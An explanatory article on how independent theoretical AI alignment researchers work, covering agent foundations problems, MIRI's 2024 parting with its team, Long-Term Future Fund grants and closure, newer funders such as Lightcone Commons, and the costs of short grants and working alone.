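# Independent research in theoretical AI alignment: how it works, its advantages and its weaknesses

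## Who independent alignment theorists are and how the arrangement arose

Independent researchers in theoretical AI alignment work on the concepts and mathematics of safe artificial intelligence without an employer to direct them. Most live on philanthropic grants that last from a few months to a year, choose their own problems, and publish on internet forums and seldom in journals. The arrangement took shape in the late 2010s and has always involved few people. In 2024 several theorists became independent, though not by choice, when the institute that employed them stopped pursuing their line of research. Some of them joined a large new nonprofit in 2026.

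### What the theorists work on

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Much of the research involves training, testing and looking inside existing language models. Agent foundations, by contrast, is mathematical and conceptual research into what agents (things that choose actions in pursuit of goals), goals and reasoning are. Its practitioners hope that it will make advanced AI predictable before anyone builds it. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), theorists intend to work out what an optimising system is and what it would mean for one to be aligned, then prove which designs are impossible and which conditions any safe design has to meet. Eventually they would use those results to design systems that stay safe even after examining and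 modifying themselves. Jeremy Gillen argues in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026) that most engineering fields can reason precisely about situations nobody has yet seen, but that AI lacks this basic ability.

One example is the question of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. In the textbook account of rational choice, an agent has a list of possible worlds, a probability P(w) for each world w, and a value U(a, w) for the outcome of taking action a in that world. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value, the sum over all w of P(w) × U(a, w). This works well when the agent is outside the thing it reasons about, as a chess program is outside the chessboard. But a real AI runs on a computer inside the world it has to predict. A complete description of that world would have to include the computer, down to the memory that stores the description,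 and a memory cannot in general hold a full description of something larger than itself. So the agent cannot have the list of possible worlds that the formula requires.

The values cause trouble as well. Suppose an agent that knows its own program must choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. It might be able to prove from the program that it will take the ten. To compare the options, it still has to ask what would happen if it took the five, which contradicts what it has proved. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the five is worth a million. People make such comparisons all the time without difficulty, and theorists want a rule that would let a machine do the same. *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, is about problems of this kind, and Gillen still recommends it as the best way to understand why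 anyone does this research.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski describes a research programme on "tiling agents", which asks when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve some safety-relevant property in its successors. Demski explains that copying the property is easy, but that the agent must also trust a successor at least as intelligent as itself, whose behaviour it cannot predict in detail. It therefore has to judge the successor on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. People might be able to use the same analysis to work out when they can justifiably trust an AI.

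Theorists can do this work alone because it needs little equipment. The state of the field also encourages working alone. Agent foundations is preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet share problems, methods or standards of success. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021) quotes Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science behind this idea, on optics before Newton, when each writer felt "forced to build his field anew from its foundations" and wrote as much for rival schools as about nature. Wentworth thinks alignment is in the same condition. Researchers lack both the answers and the right way to frame the questions, so finding a frame is part of the job. Each theorist therefore needs their own research agenda, which is a set of chosen problems, methods for attacking them and reasons for expecting them to matter.

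### Degrees of independence

An independent researcher sets their own research agenda and lives on grants or savings, with no employer. Wentworth distinguishes being self-employed from having no template to follow, where the researcher has to decide what to work on and why. The two usually go together in independent research, but someone on a grant who works through a mentor's list of problems is self-employed without being independent in the fuller sense. An employee whose institute lets them follow their curiosity may be closer to it.

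Lone grantees are at one end of the range. Wentworth, then 29, expected to make about $90,000 in 2021, spent about a day on each grant application and usually had an answer within a month or so. Loose groups come next. Their members keep their own agendas but write together or share administration. Wentworth and David Lorell publish together, for example on how different minds might arrive at the same concepts. Such a group may use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives donations for the group and handles its accounts.

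A small nonprofit has its own money and colleagues, though the founder may still set the whole agenda. Work on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI, is on roughly this scale. Arb Research puts it at three full-time equivalents and lists four funders, two of them British government bodies. A group like this is in a different position from one person with a single grant, even if both choose their problems freely.

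Employees of an institute, who have a salary and a manager, are the least independent. Those who give up the salary may gain freedom to publish as well as freedom to choose a problem, though they may get one without the other. Demski, a former institute employee, came away with "a somewhat burned-out feeling" about highly secretive work and hoped to do more of the research in the open.

### From one institute to many grantees

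That employer was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the early home of agent foundations. It originally aimed to bring about superhuman AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI says it turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built up communities interested in existential risk and in better reasoning, and from 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations. Work from MIRI and the community around it includes logical induction (a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them) and functional decision theory, a rival to textbook decision theory.

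Two things then made it easier to do this kind of work without joining MIRI. The first was funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that ran from 2017 to 2026, made many of the small grants to individuals. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, says the fund made more than 820 grants for work on AI and other long-term risks. They totalled just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each.

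The other was a place to publish, the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research. The team behind the discussion site LessWrong launched it in October 2018 to succeed the older Agent Foundations Forum. According to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), some 50 to 100 vetted members could post there directly, while everyone else wrote on LessWrong or submitted work for review. Oliver Habryka, the forum's lead developer, wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) that one core goal was to make it easier for new people to start technical research. A forum post also gave outsiders something to show grantmakers, as Wentworth stressed to newcomers.

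The pool of small grants grew quickly. In the round that the Long-Term Future Fund reported in *April 2019* (2019), 21 recipients shared $875,150. The managers had reopened applications for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. The fund spent $1.4 million in 2020. By its *May 2021* report (2021), it had made 27 grants worth $1.65 million since the previous November, and the managers expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year. These sums also cover organisations and subjects other than AI, so they show how much money had become available but give little indication of how many theorists received it. Still, Wentworth's career fits the dates well. Wentworth quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things and got a first grant in late 2019. Two years later, Wentworth told postgraduates and adjunct professors that they could probably earn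 more as independent alignment researchers than in their current jobs, and that the main grantmaker complained of too few good projects.

People like Wentworth sought out this way of working, while MIRI's theorists became independent after the organization changed its priorities. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that broad public communication and policy change had become its top priority. It had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. In its *June 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers.

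MIRI explained that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had originally set up and backed the team, had watched AI capabilities advance and no longer expected this type of work to yield significant results soon enough. Senior leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it a separate group with MIRI as fiscal sponsor and funds reserved for its use, but decided against both. MIRI praised the team's work and described the decision as "parting ways". Demski, who was soon looking for funding, wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

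Readers of the newsletter disagreed about whether this was a loss. One asked why an organisation that wants to pause AI would not pay for research to do during the pause. A MIRI staff member, who thought it better that the research exist than not, replied that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the move but dropped it after talking to the team and concluding that the theorists would be better off on their own, where they could raise money and set their agendas without depending on an organisation that did not believe in their work. This reader was by then helping to arrange fiscal sponsorship, and reported that the team had no agreed leadership or common agenda. Another commenter saw no need for a common agenda and preferred an umbrella organisation for individuals, with closer collaboration if it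 came about naturally.

Some of them were independent only briefly. In 2026 Garrabrant, Demski, Gillen, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni formed a new agent foundations team at Resolution, a large nonprofit that aims to automate much of alignment research.

### How many people work this way

Nobody appears to have counted independent alignment theorists specifically. The closest recent headcount is Arb Research's 2025 survey, which lists eight people under agent foundations but does not estimate the total. It estimates one to ten full-time equivalents for each of five neighbouring theoretical agendas, which cover topics such as how concepts form and how to keep an AI willing to accept correction. Adding Kosoy's three gives a range of 8 to 53.

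The sum overstates the number of people, because some appear on more than one list. Demski is the only name under tiling agents and also appears under agent foundations, while Wentworth and Lorell each appear under two agendas. Without repeats, the seven lists contain 28 people, some of whom have posts at universities or institutes. The lists also omit people. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and admit that they mostly captured legible work, meaning work whose quality an outsider can judge without long study. They would tend to miss a theorist in the second year of an unpublished project.

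Attendance at meetings gives a rough check. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a five-day conference of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. Such a meeting also draws academics and institute staff, and some independents will not have attended.

Independent researchers are easy to miscount, as an older and broader estimate shows. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) used about six months of Alignment Forum authors to estimate that about 80 people worked outside the listed organisations. That group covers all of AI safety and mixes independents with academics and trainees. An earlier version had counted forum authors less strictly, until a commenter looked up eight of the year's most prominent ones. Six had an employer or programme, the commenter could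 not place the seventh, and only one, Neel Nanda, was independent.

Together, these figures suggest that between 10 and 40 people were doing theoretical alignment research independently in 2025. This range is a guess, and its upper end assumes a broad definition of theory. The total is small enough that a single announcement like Resolution's can change it noticeably.

### What is in dispute

The main arguments for working independently are intellectual freedom and speed. If the current ways of framing alignment are inadequate, as Wentworth argues, the field needs people who are not committed to the strategies of its senior researchers and organisations, and independent researchers are not tied to an existing agenda. Someone who can apply for funding in a day and publish work the evening it is finished also has more time for research, at least in principle.

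Critics say first that independent theorists are isolated. A theorist who uses concepts of their own may have nobody nearby who understands those concepts well enough to object, and must spend much of the working week explaining them. Critics also consider the forum's review weak, because its members decide what to promote and no journal referee has to check a proof. Progress is hard to judge when a theory concerns machines that do not yet exist. Researchers also leave or run out of funding, sometimes before an agenda has had time to produce much.

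How serious these weaknesses are depends on the alternative to independent work. For Wentworth in 2019, the alternative was probably another job in data science. In 2026, a theorist with the same interests might compare a grant with a salaried post at Resolution.

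## How short grants pay for theoretical work

When a short grant runs out, the theorist has to apply again, find another funder or live on savings. A salaried researcher, by contrast, can usually count on next year's pay.

John Wentworth, whose first grant came in late 2019, has been through this cycle several times. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* report lists a $50,000 grant to Wentworth among its highlights, although the managers recommended it to a private funder rather than paying it from the fund. In September 2022 the fund awarded Wentworth $180,000 for another year, twice the income Wentworth had expected for 2021. Most theorists the fund supported received far less.

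### Winning the first grant

Wentworth spent about a day on the application, but most of the work comes before it. Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* relays a rough model of successful applicants from Oliver Habryka, then one of the fund's managers. They usually had an application that showed they understood the alignment problem and had a real plan for attacking it, a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted, or writing already published online that gave the managers the same confidence.

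Good applications were rare. Applicants tended to write as if for an academic committee, but Habryka wanted something closer to an email explaining what they planned to do. Newcomers seldom knew anyone who could vouch for them, so Wentworth advised them to publish first. He also advised putting examples before abstractions, because even technically trained readers skip pages of dense mathematics. In the spirit of Richard Hamming, a mathematician who asked colleagues at Bell Labs why they were not working on the important problems in their fields, Wentworth wanted applicants to say what the most important problems were and how they would solve them. He guessed that a large majority of people who could clearly answer both questions got funded.

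This groundwork might take someone with Wentworth's background a few months, and nobody pays for it. Wentworth did some of it while still employed. Getting a first grant therefore tends to depend on having savings or free evenings as well as good ideas.

The managers did not have to follow the mathematics. In April 2023 the fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000, half of a two-year stipend, with MIRI paying the other half. Habryka, who assessed the grant, had engaged relatively little with the core of Kosoy's agenda and had found nobody who could explain it straightforwardly. Habryka relied on positive references and on the understanding Kosoy had shown in other people's discussions, and warned readers not to put much trust in any specific prediction about what the work would achieve. Relying on trusted references lets the fund support research it cannot assess, but it does not help an equally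 good theorist whom nobody in the community knows.

A theorist with a record of results can get grants even when a funder disagrees with their research directions, as Alex Turner did. Turner received $30,000 in 2020 to study when AI designs seek power over their environment, another $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022. In April 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for a full year. Habryka strongly disagreed with most of Turner's directions throughout, but counted these grants among the best the fund had made in recent years because Turner kept getting more out of those directions than Habryka had expected. Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that proved a funder at least partly wrong. A theorist has to produce something before benefiting from that attitude, and Turner had three years of smaller grants in which to do so.

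### What a stipend covers

EA Funds reports that the fund's roughly 820 grants averaged about $42,000 each. The average grant would support one person for less than six months at the $90,000 a year that Wentworth earned in 2021.

The mean covers very different grants. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund spent $316,000 on a training programme for alignment researchers and $8,000 on Alex Altair's attempt at a theoretical framework for optimisation. Jeremy Gillen received $40,000 for six months, and Matt MacDermott $24,000 for three months of agent foundations. Zhengbo Xiang received $30,000 to spend 18 months studying corrigibility, the property of an AI that accepts correction. Per month, Xiang's grant was worth about a ninth of Wentworth's. The differences probably reflect where people lived, how experienced they were, how much they asked for and how highly the managers rated them.

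When setting a stipend, the managers often started from about 70% of what they thought the person could earn in industry. They wanted to keep good researchers from returning to better-paid jobs while discouraging people who just wanted a year without a boss. Habryka thought that self-employed people needed 20 to 40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Without this addition, the stipend is worth only about 50 to 58% of the industry salary (0.7 divided by 1.4 or by 1.2).

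People thinking of taking a grant have found it hard to get advice on these costs. One asked on a forum whether a $50,000 grant was better or worse than $50,000 in wages after tax, and how grantees dealt with healthcare, disability insurance and pensions. They liked the idea of full-time research but could not see how it would work for someone in mid-career who wanted to raise a family. Someone replied that grantees are essentially freelancers and should look up advice for freelancers. This is sensible but limited advice, because grantees have only a handful of possible funders, while freelancers usually have more possible customers.

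A researcher who already had a year or two of funding said that getting a first grant was quite easy, but that there was no plan for what came afterwards apart from finding a job at a lab. The researcher added that useful work required at least a year of study first, so someone who left a career for a one-year project would be away for two years and might not be able to return. Some people leave the field because of this uncertainty.

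Savings reduce the risk, but they are hard to build up from a short stipend. A grantee who spends $5,000 a month would need $15,000 to cover three months between grants, which is more than a third of a six-month grant of $40,000 before tax.

The fund's managers did not always think a grant was the best outcome. When Joseph Bloom applied for a grant in 2023 to study the inner workings of small AI models, the manager Thomas Larsen encouraged him to apply for jobs as well, because Larsen thought people were generally more productive inside an organisation. Such jobs were scarce, so the fund gave Bloom $50,000 for six months.

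### Delays and scarce money

The fund still made quick decisions like those Wentworth described, with a median response time of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023. But one person who applied at the end of April 2023 was still waiting about four months later and had sent two emails without an answer. A manager apologised for missing the emails.

The managers had much more to read by then. Applications averaged 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, and most of the managers had other jobs. They also published less of their reasoning, having said in the December 2021 report that they would describe most grants in a single sentence. This gave later applicants less to learn from.

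Money became scarce at about the same time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had become large donors to this kind of work, collapsed in November 2022, and the fund raised its standards. By the managers' ratings, 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022 would not have met the new standards. A theorist with one of those grants could have done as well as expected and still been refused a renewal.

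In July 2023 the fund had $992,870 in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month. The managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had met their standard for funding. At least one applicant who hadn't known about the hold later suspected that it had affected their application. About 45% of the fund's money in 2022 had come from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large grantmaker from which the managers were trying to become more independent.

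To show donors what more money would buy, the managers later wrote fictionalised versions of grants they had narrowly accepted or rejected, without revealing which were which. One was $60,000 for six months of independent research on how language models might behave deceptively. Another was $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of neural networks with readable programs. A third was $65,000 for three people to build a test of goal-directed behaviour in language models. None of the projects was in agent foundations. The investigators in all three had published in recognised venues, so a theorist near the funding threshold was competing with people whose records an outsider could check in minutes.

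### What repeated renewals do to research

Shorter grants have to be renewed more often, which gives funding more chances to lapse. Suppose, for illustration, that each renewal succeeds independently with probability 0.8. A theorist who starts with a six-month grant needs five renewals to stay funded for three years, and the chance of getting all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. With one-year grants, the theorist needs only two renewals, and the chance is 0.8^2, or 64%. More generally, if p is the probability of renewal and each grant lasts L years, the chance of T years without a break is p^(T/L − 1).

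For six-month grants to be as safe as one-year grants in this example, each renewal would have to succeed about 91% of the time.

Now suppose that managers are somewhat more willing to renew grants for work that has already produced results. One theorist studies questions that yield a readable result every few months and has a 0.9 chance of renewal each time. Another is working on a proof that may take two years, and her chance of renewal is 0.6 each time. The table gives each theorist's chance of being funded for three years without a break.

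| Chance of each renewal (illustrative) | Six-month grants, five renewals | One-year grants, two renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (early results) | 59% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 64% |
| 0.6 (slow proof) | 8% | 36% |

With one-year grants, the theorist with early results is a little over twice as likely to stay funded for three years as the one without. With six-month grants, that theorist is more than seven times as likely. The managers have the same mild preference, but they act on it more often when grants are short.

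The wait for a funding decision makes this worse. If a decision takes a month, a six-month grantee who wants no break in income has to apply by the end of the fifth month. If it takes three months, they have to apply halfway through the grant, when they may have little to report except a plan. A theorist can adapt by choosing problems that break into small pieces, or by writing more explanations for outsiders. Wentworth considers such explanations a necessary part of the work in a field without shared concepts, so time spent on them is not entirely wasted.

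Renewals are not independent of each other, since somebody who has won four probably has a better than average chance at the fifth. A refusal also need not end a career if another funder steps in. Short grants help the field by letting a fund try out people with no record. The $180,000 that supported Wentworth for a year would have paid for four half-year trials on Gillen's terms. The case for longer grants is therefore stronger for people who have shown they can do the research than for newcomers.

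### Evidence from the life sciences

Nobody appears to have compared long and short grants for alignment theorists, though Nuño Sempere has evaluated some of the fund's early grantees. The best-known comparison is *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), in which the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding accomplished life scientists in the United States.

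The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private philanthropy, appoints investigators for five-year terms and lets them change direction. Its first review is fairly lenient, and if it does not renew an appointment, it phases out support over two years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, typically paid for a defined project over three to five years and was less forgiving when a project failed. Manso's earlier theoretical work predicted that HHMI's approach would produce more exploration, because people try risky ideas when early failure does them little harm and later success is well rewarded.

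HHMI does not choose its investigators at random, so the economists compared 73 investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the investigators, then measured how much each group's output changed after the date of appointment. This method removes the effect of any fixed difference in talent between the groups, but not the effect of a difference in how fast people were already improving.

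They estimated that HHMI funding increased the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than the least cited work of their own earlier careers. If HHMI had just picked people who were about to succeed anyway, there would be little reason to expect more failures too. The subject keywords on their papers also changed more, which also suggests that they were trying new things.

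These results make it plausible that longer and more forgiving grants would help alignment theorists, but the percentages do not apply to them directly. HHMI investigators had prestige, generous budgets and scientific feedback as well as time, and the economists could not separate the effects of each. The investigators were also established scientists with university posts, while most alignment grantees are neither established nor employed. The study compared terms of about three to five years with terms of five years or more, and alignment grants are often shorter than either. Citations are also a far better measure of success in biology than in a field where much of the work appears on a forum and concerns machines that do not yet exist.

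Pure mathematics is closer to agent foundations than biology is. In an online argument with Wentworth, one commenter attributed France's success in mathematics (13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the much larger United States) to its unusually many secure, publicly funded posts. One country's medals are weak evidence, since France also selects and trains its mathematicians differently. Wentworth had argued earlier in the exchange that large amounts of money from officials who cannot tell good alignment research from bad would fill the field with useless work, and that no funding would be better than public funding. Another commenter noted that mathematicians can at least check each other's proofs, whereas a correct proof in alignment may have no bearing on real AI. Both objections are about how to choose people for secure funding, and neither is a reason to keep well-chosen people on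 six-month grants.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The fund's managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back and that the fund would close. It still had about $3.7 million. Caleb Parikh (2026), the fund's last head, gave the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, and noted that other managers might disagree with some of them.

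Few funders gave money for AI safety in 2017, but other grantmakers had since set up large programmes, so the fund was needed less. Its managers also had other work they considered more valuable. The fund had always relied on part-time managers who did research or ran organisations, and Parikh doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop the deep understanding needed to spot neglected ideas. But the fund's small grants took a lot of processing, which suits dedicated staff better.

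The remaining reason directly concerns independent researchers. EA Funds is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity. When a charity funds another charity, it can rely on the recipient's legal status, but when it pays an individual, it must make sure that the person's work counts as charitable. Parikh listed grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy among the legally complex kinds. Most of the fund's grants caused no trouble, but the unusual ones, including many of those Parikh was most excited about, created a disproportionate amount of work and risk for CEA. Over time, Parikh increasingly considered only grants that CEA could easily handle. Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

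The managers decided to send about $2.8 million to existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. The remaining amount, about $0.9 million, went to start a successor at EA Funds. They did not pass on the fund's name, because Parikh thought its reputation belonged to the people who had made the decisions.

### What individuals can apply for now

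The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. The EA Forum's page on the *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives its launch date as 11 August. Individuals can apply at any time, without an introduction, and most grants will be below $150,000. EA Funds promises quick and reliable answers but has not committed to a specific number of days, and it warns that the first months will be slower. CEA is also working on making grants to individuals less cumbersome.

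The new fund suits theorists less obviously than the old one did. EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of schemes for developing people but too few organisations able to absorb the money it expects to arrive. It wants to give new projects their first funding. A theorist in the fourth year of the same agenda is eligible, but is not the kind of applicant EA Funds mainly wants. The starting budget of about $1 million is also small. It would cover 23 grants of the old fund's mean size across technical research, policy and everything else in scope, although EA Funds hopes to raise much more. EA Funds promised quarterly reports, with the first due before the end of 2026, and asked to be judged by them. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had not yet assessed the fund when it launched (*Effective Altruism Funds*, 2026).

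*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a market-like platform in which donors keep control of their own money and can follow the advice of paid evaluators. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they should receive money, and each donor decides how far to trust each evaluator. When two donors want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, a donor with $10 million might be willing to give a theorist up to $60,000, and a donor with $5 million up to $90,000. The first donor pays $40,000 of the first $60,000, and the second pays the other $20,000 plus the remaining $30,000. The theorist receives $90,000, the higher of the two limits.

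Nobody can veto a grant on the platform, which should suit unusual theoretical work because one enthusiastic evaluator with enough money to direct can fund a project that everyone else ignores. The theorist still has to find that evaluator, and evaluators may ignore applications outside their expertise. Staff also give each application an initial rating of one to five stars before evaluators see it. An evaluator earns 2% of the money directed through them, or $800 on a $40,000 stipend. That is poor pay for spending several days on a dense mathematical agenda, unless doing it well persuades donors to trust the evaluator with more money.

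The evaluators for the first round included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who by the time MIRI parted with its agent foundations team had stopped expecting such work to produce significant results soon enough. Parikh and Habryka, who had both assessed grants for the old fund, also took part. A commenter on the fund's closure wrote that in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers, which the commenter thought inevitable but worth admitting. Like the reliance on trusted references, these ties favor people who are already known.

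The terms for individuals are good on paper. On Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* page (2026), applicants say what they are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, and give some logistical details. Staff work out whether an individual's research counts as charitable and provide fiscal sponsorship if it does. If it does not, the applicant can still receive money from donors who can make other kinds of grants. Habryka warns that it is nearly impossible to send grants to Russia or India. One reader in India suggested using a contract for research services to get round the law on foreign donations, and Habryka agreed to look into it.

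The first round's weak point was the long wait for money. Applications closed on 23 August 2026, decisions were due around 23 October, and the money was supposed to follow within a month, so a theorist had to apply three months before needing it. Anyone who missed the deadline by a day could expect an answer around 23 January and the money perhaps a month later, a total wait of six months, which is as long as many of the grants. When a reader complained about such waits, Habryka replied that they would average about two months in later rounds and that monthly rounds, probably from early 2027, might cut them to two or three weeks.

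Donors on the platform can also give people they trust a budget for grants that don't have to wait for a round. If one of them gives a theorist $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to that theorist refills the budget. Habryka aims for most successful applicants in later rounds to get at least part of their money within two weeks. This would help theorists get through a gap in funding, although such grants were limited in the first round.

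Lightcone Commons has since settled its first round and published a report on the results. How often individuals win renewals matters more to a theorist than the size of the first grant, but one round is not enough to measure it.

Another source of quick money is Manifund, a platform that gives budgets to experts called regrantors. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give* (2026), 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. The mean grant was about $15,400, or two months of Wentworth's 2021 income.

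More places to apply would protect theorists better if the money behind them came from unrelated sources. Habryka's tentative list for the first round totalled about $24 million, of which roughly $15 million was to come from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both made their fortunes in technology. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both are heavily exposed to the value of AI companies and asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading labs lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter would have put the chance of such a fall at over 10%.

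## What working alone does to the research

A grant pays for a theorist's time but does not provide colleagues. In a university department or a company, colleagues notice mistakes early and say when a project is not worth another month. They also pass on unwritten skills and share knowledge the researcher lacks. Independent researchers have to find this help elsewhere or work without it.

### Errors nobody catches early

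Wentworth and Lorell's work on how different minds arrive at the same concepts shows how long a mistake can last. It relies on what they call natural latents. A latent is a hidden variable that explains why two observed things are correlated. One reader gave the example of temperature, which affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples. If you know the temperature, looking at your skin tells you almost nothing more about the mirror. If you have seen the mirror, looking at your skin tells you almost nothing more about the temperature. A latent is called natural if it has both of these properties and they also hold with mirror and skin swapped.

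In this example, the exact temperature can't be determined from the mirror, so the latent is "stochastic". A natural latent is "deterministic" if either observation alone almost completely determines its value, such as whether it is cold enough for both effects to appear. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, with errors at most a constant factor larger.

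Call the observations X and Y, the stochastic latent V and the deterministic one D. I(A;B|C) is the information that A gives about B when C is already known, and H(A|B) is the uncertainty left in A when B is known. In the form Lorell later used, the claim is that for every V there is a D such that

H(D|X) + H(D|Y) + I(X;Y|D) ≤ C × [I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X) + I(X;Y|V)],

where the constant C is the same for all X and Y.

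In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. They spent most of the next four months working on the problem and published their own proof in August as *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). The proof depended on a step from a post published the day before, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). This step replaces a latent with one drawn at random using only one of the observations, and they believed it would multiply the error by at most a small factor. They expected the theorem to support nearly all their later work on natural latents, and by early September they had announced a paper, *Natural Latents*, that relied on the theorem.

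The step was wrong. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had begun working through the proof for practice, as a project of the loose research group Dovetail, and hoped to improve the multiple. As they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days confirming it. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that the step's error had no upper limit. Lorell (2025) dates their discovery to about mid-October, eight weeks after the post.

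Eight weeks is quick compared with journal refereeing. Wentworth and Lorell worked as a pair, but two people who build a proof together can easily come to share its mistaken assumptions. Wentworth had mentioned in August that they found the key simplification while relying on something they wrongly thought they had already proved. They needed another person with a reason to check every line. Gillen had commented early on that part of the argument felt like magic and was a little suspicious, but finding the flaw took days of work that nobody had been assigned to do.

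### Nobody says which problem to drop

Alex Altair, the grantee working on a theory of optimisation, spent most of 2022 unsure how long to continue. Altair's *My first year in AI alignment* describes how a four-week course project on what optimisation is grew into a year's work. In December Altair questioned whether to spend several more months on it and tried applying the ideas to other alignment problems, without a clear result.

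Altair had no research partner or mentor, and so lacked rapid sanity checks, among other things. People who heard the details of the work never objected strongly enough to suggest a fundamental mistake, but they also never said they could use the ideas in their own research. Altair took the lack of praise as weak evidence that the work was going badly, but knew that good research is also often slow and unrewarding. A colleague who needed a theory of optimisation could have given more useful feedback by trying to apply Altair's. After Altair published the account, readers wrote that they were eager for the rest of the optimisation work, and Altair said their responses helped in judging its value.

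A former MIRI contractor got stuck more badly. *Retrospective 12 sic months since MIRI* describes how the contractor set out to decide whether MIRI was right that only its kind of research had a chance, and planned to stop and reconsider at the end of September. When the deadline came, they still didn't know what to do next, so they carried on without setting another. Over the next two months, their productivity slowly came to a halt. They were embarrassed by their lack of progress and stopped wanting to talk to people, which made it less likely that anyone would help.

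The contractor eventually gave up trying to decide and applied for whatever training was available. In January they joined a machine learning engineering course in London and began explaining their half-formed ideas to other participants. A researcher in the same office offered to spend a weekend building a first version of an experiment. Within a month the contractor had a project and a way to test whether to do MIRI's kind of research at all. They credit both the company of other people and the relief of no longer having to work everything out at once, so it is hard to say how much colleagues helped the recovery.

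Groups can also fail to stop a bad project. In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, an engineer describes putting 453 hours into a risky project at AI Safety Camp, a programme for research teams, and concludes that the team should have stopped. The former MIRI contractor later supervised four junior researchers and was reluctant to change direction when that meant throwing out somebody's work. Someone working alone doesn't have to consider a colleague's feelings before dropping work.

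### Skills that nobody passes on

Much of a researcher's skill is tacit, meaning the researcher cannot fully put it into words. It includes judging when an approach has stopped working and how much to read before trying something. Doctoral students learn it partly by watching a supervisor make these decisions.

The Long-Term Future Fund paid for Bart Bussmann to try independent alignment research for two months. Bussmann looked for an open problem in each of several subfields, worked on it for a week or two and kept track of feelings of hope and progress. Bussmann loved the freedom to work on whatever seemed most interesting or important, and found it easier than expected to start contributing. The hard parts were choosing problems, deciding when to switch and whether to finish an old project before starting a new one, all of which Bussmann had to do alone. Nobody could say whether a day's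 work had been enough, and taking a holiday could bring guilt.

Running experiments took less time than Bussmann expected, but choosing the next step and writing up results took much longer. Bussmann concluded that more time should have gone into thinking with pen and paper, which an experienced colleague might have pointed out in the first week. In the second month, Bussmann got a desk in a local effective altruism office, which made a big difference even without a paid mentor. The people there gave quick feedback, made sure Bussmann took breaks and listened to Bussmann's frustrations. Bussmann wanted to continue but did not get the next grant, and signed up to deliver food while looking for another.

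Altair was similarly unsure whether to spend six months on mathematics textbooks or get on with research. Altair could usually follow the first chapter of a textbook but had proved no theorems that year. Someone who had trained a few theorists could probably have answered the question after an afternoon with Altair at a whiteboard.

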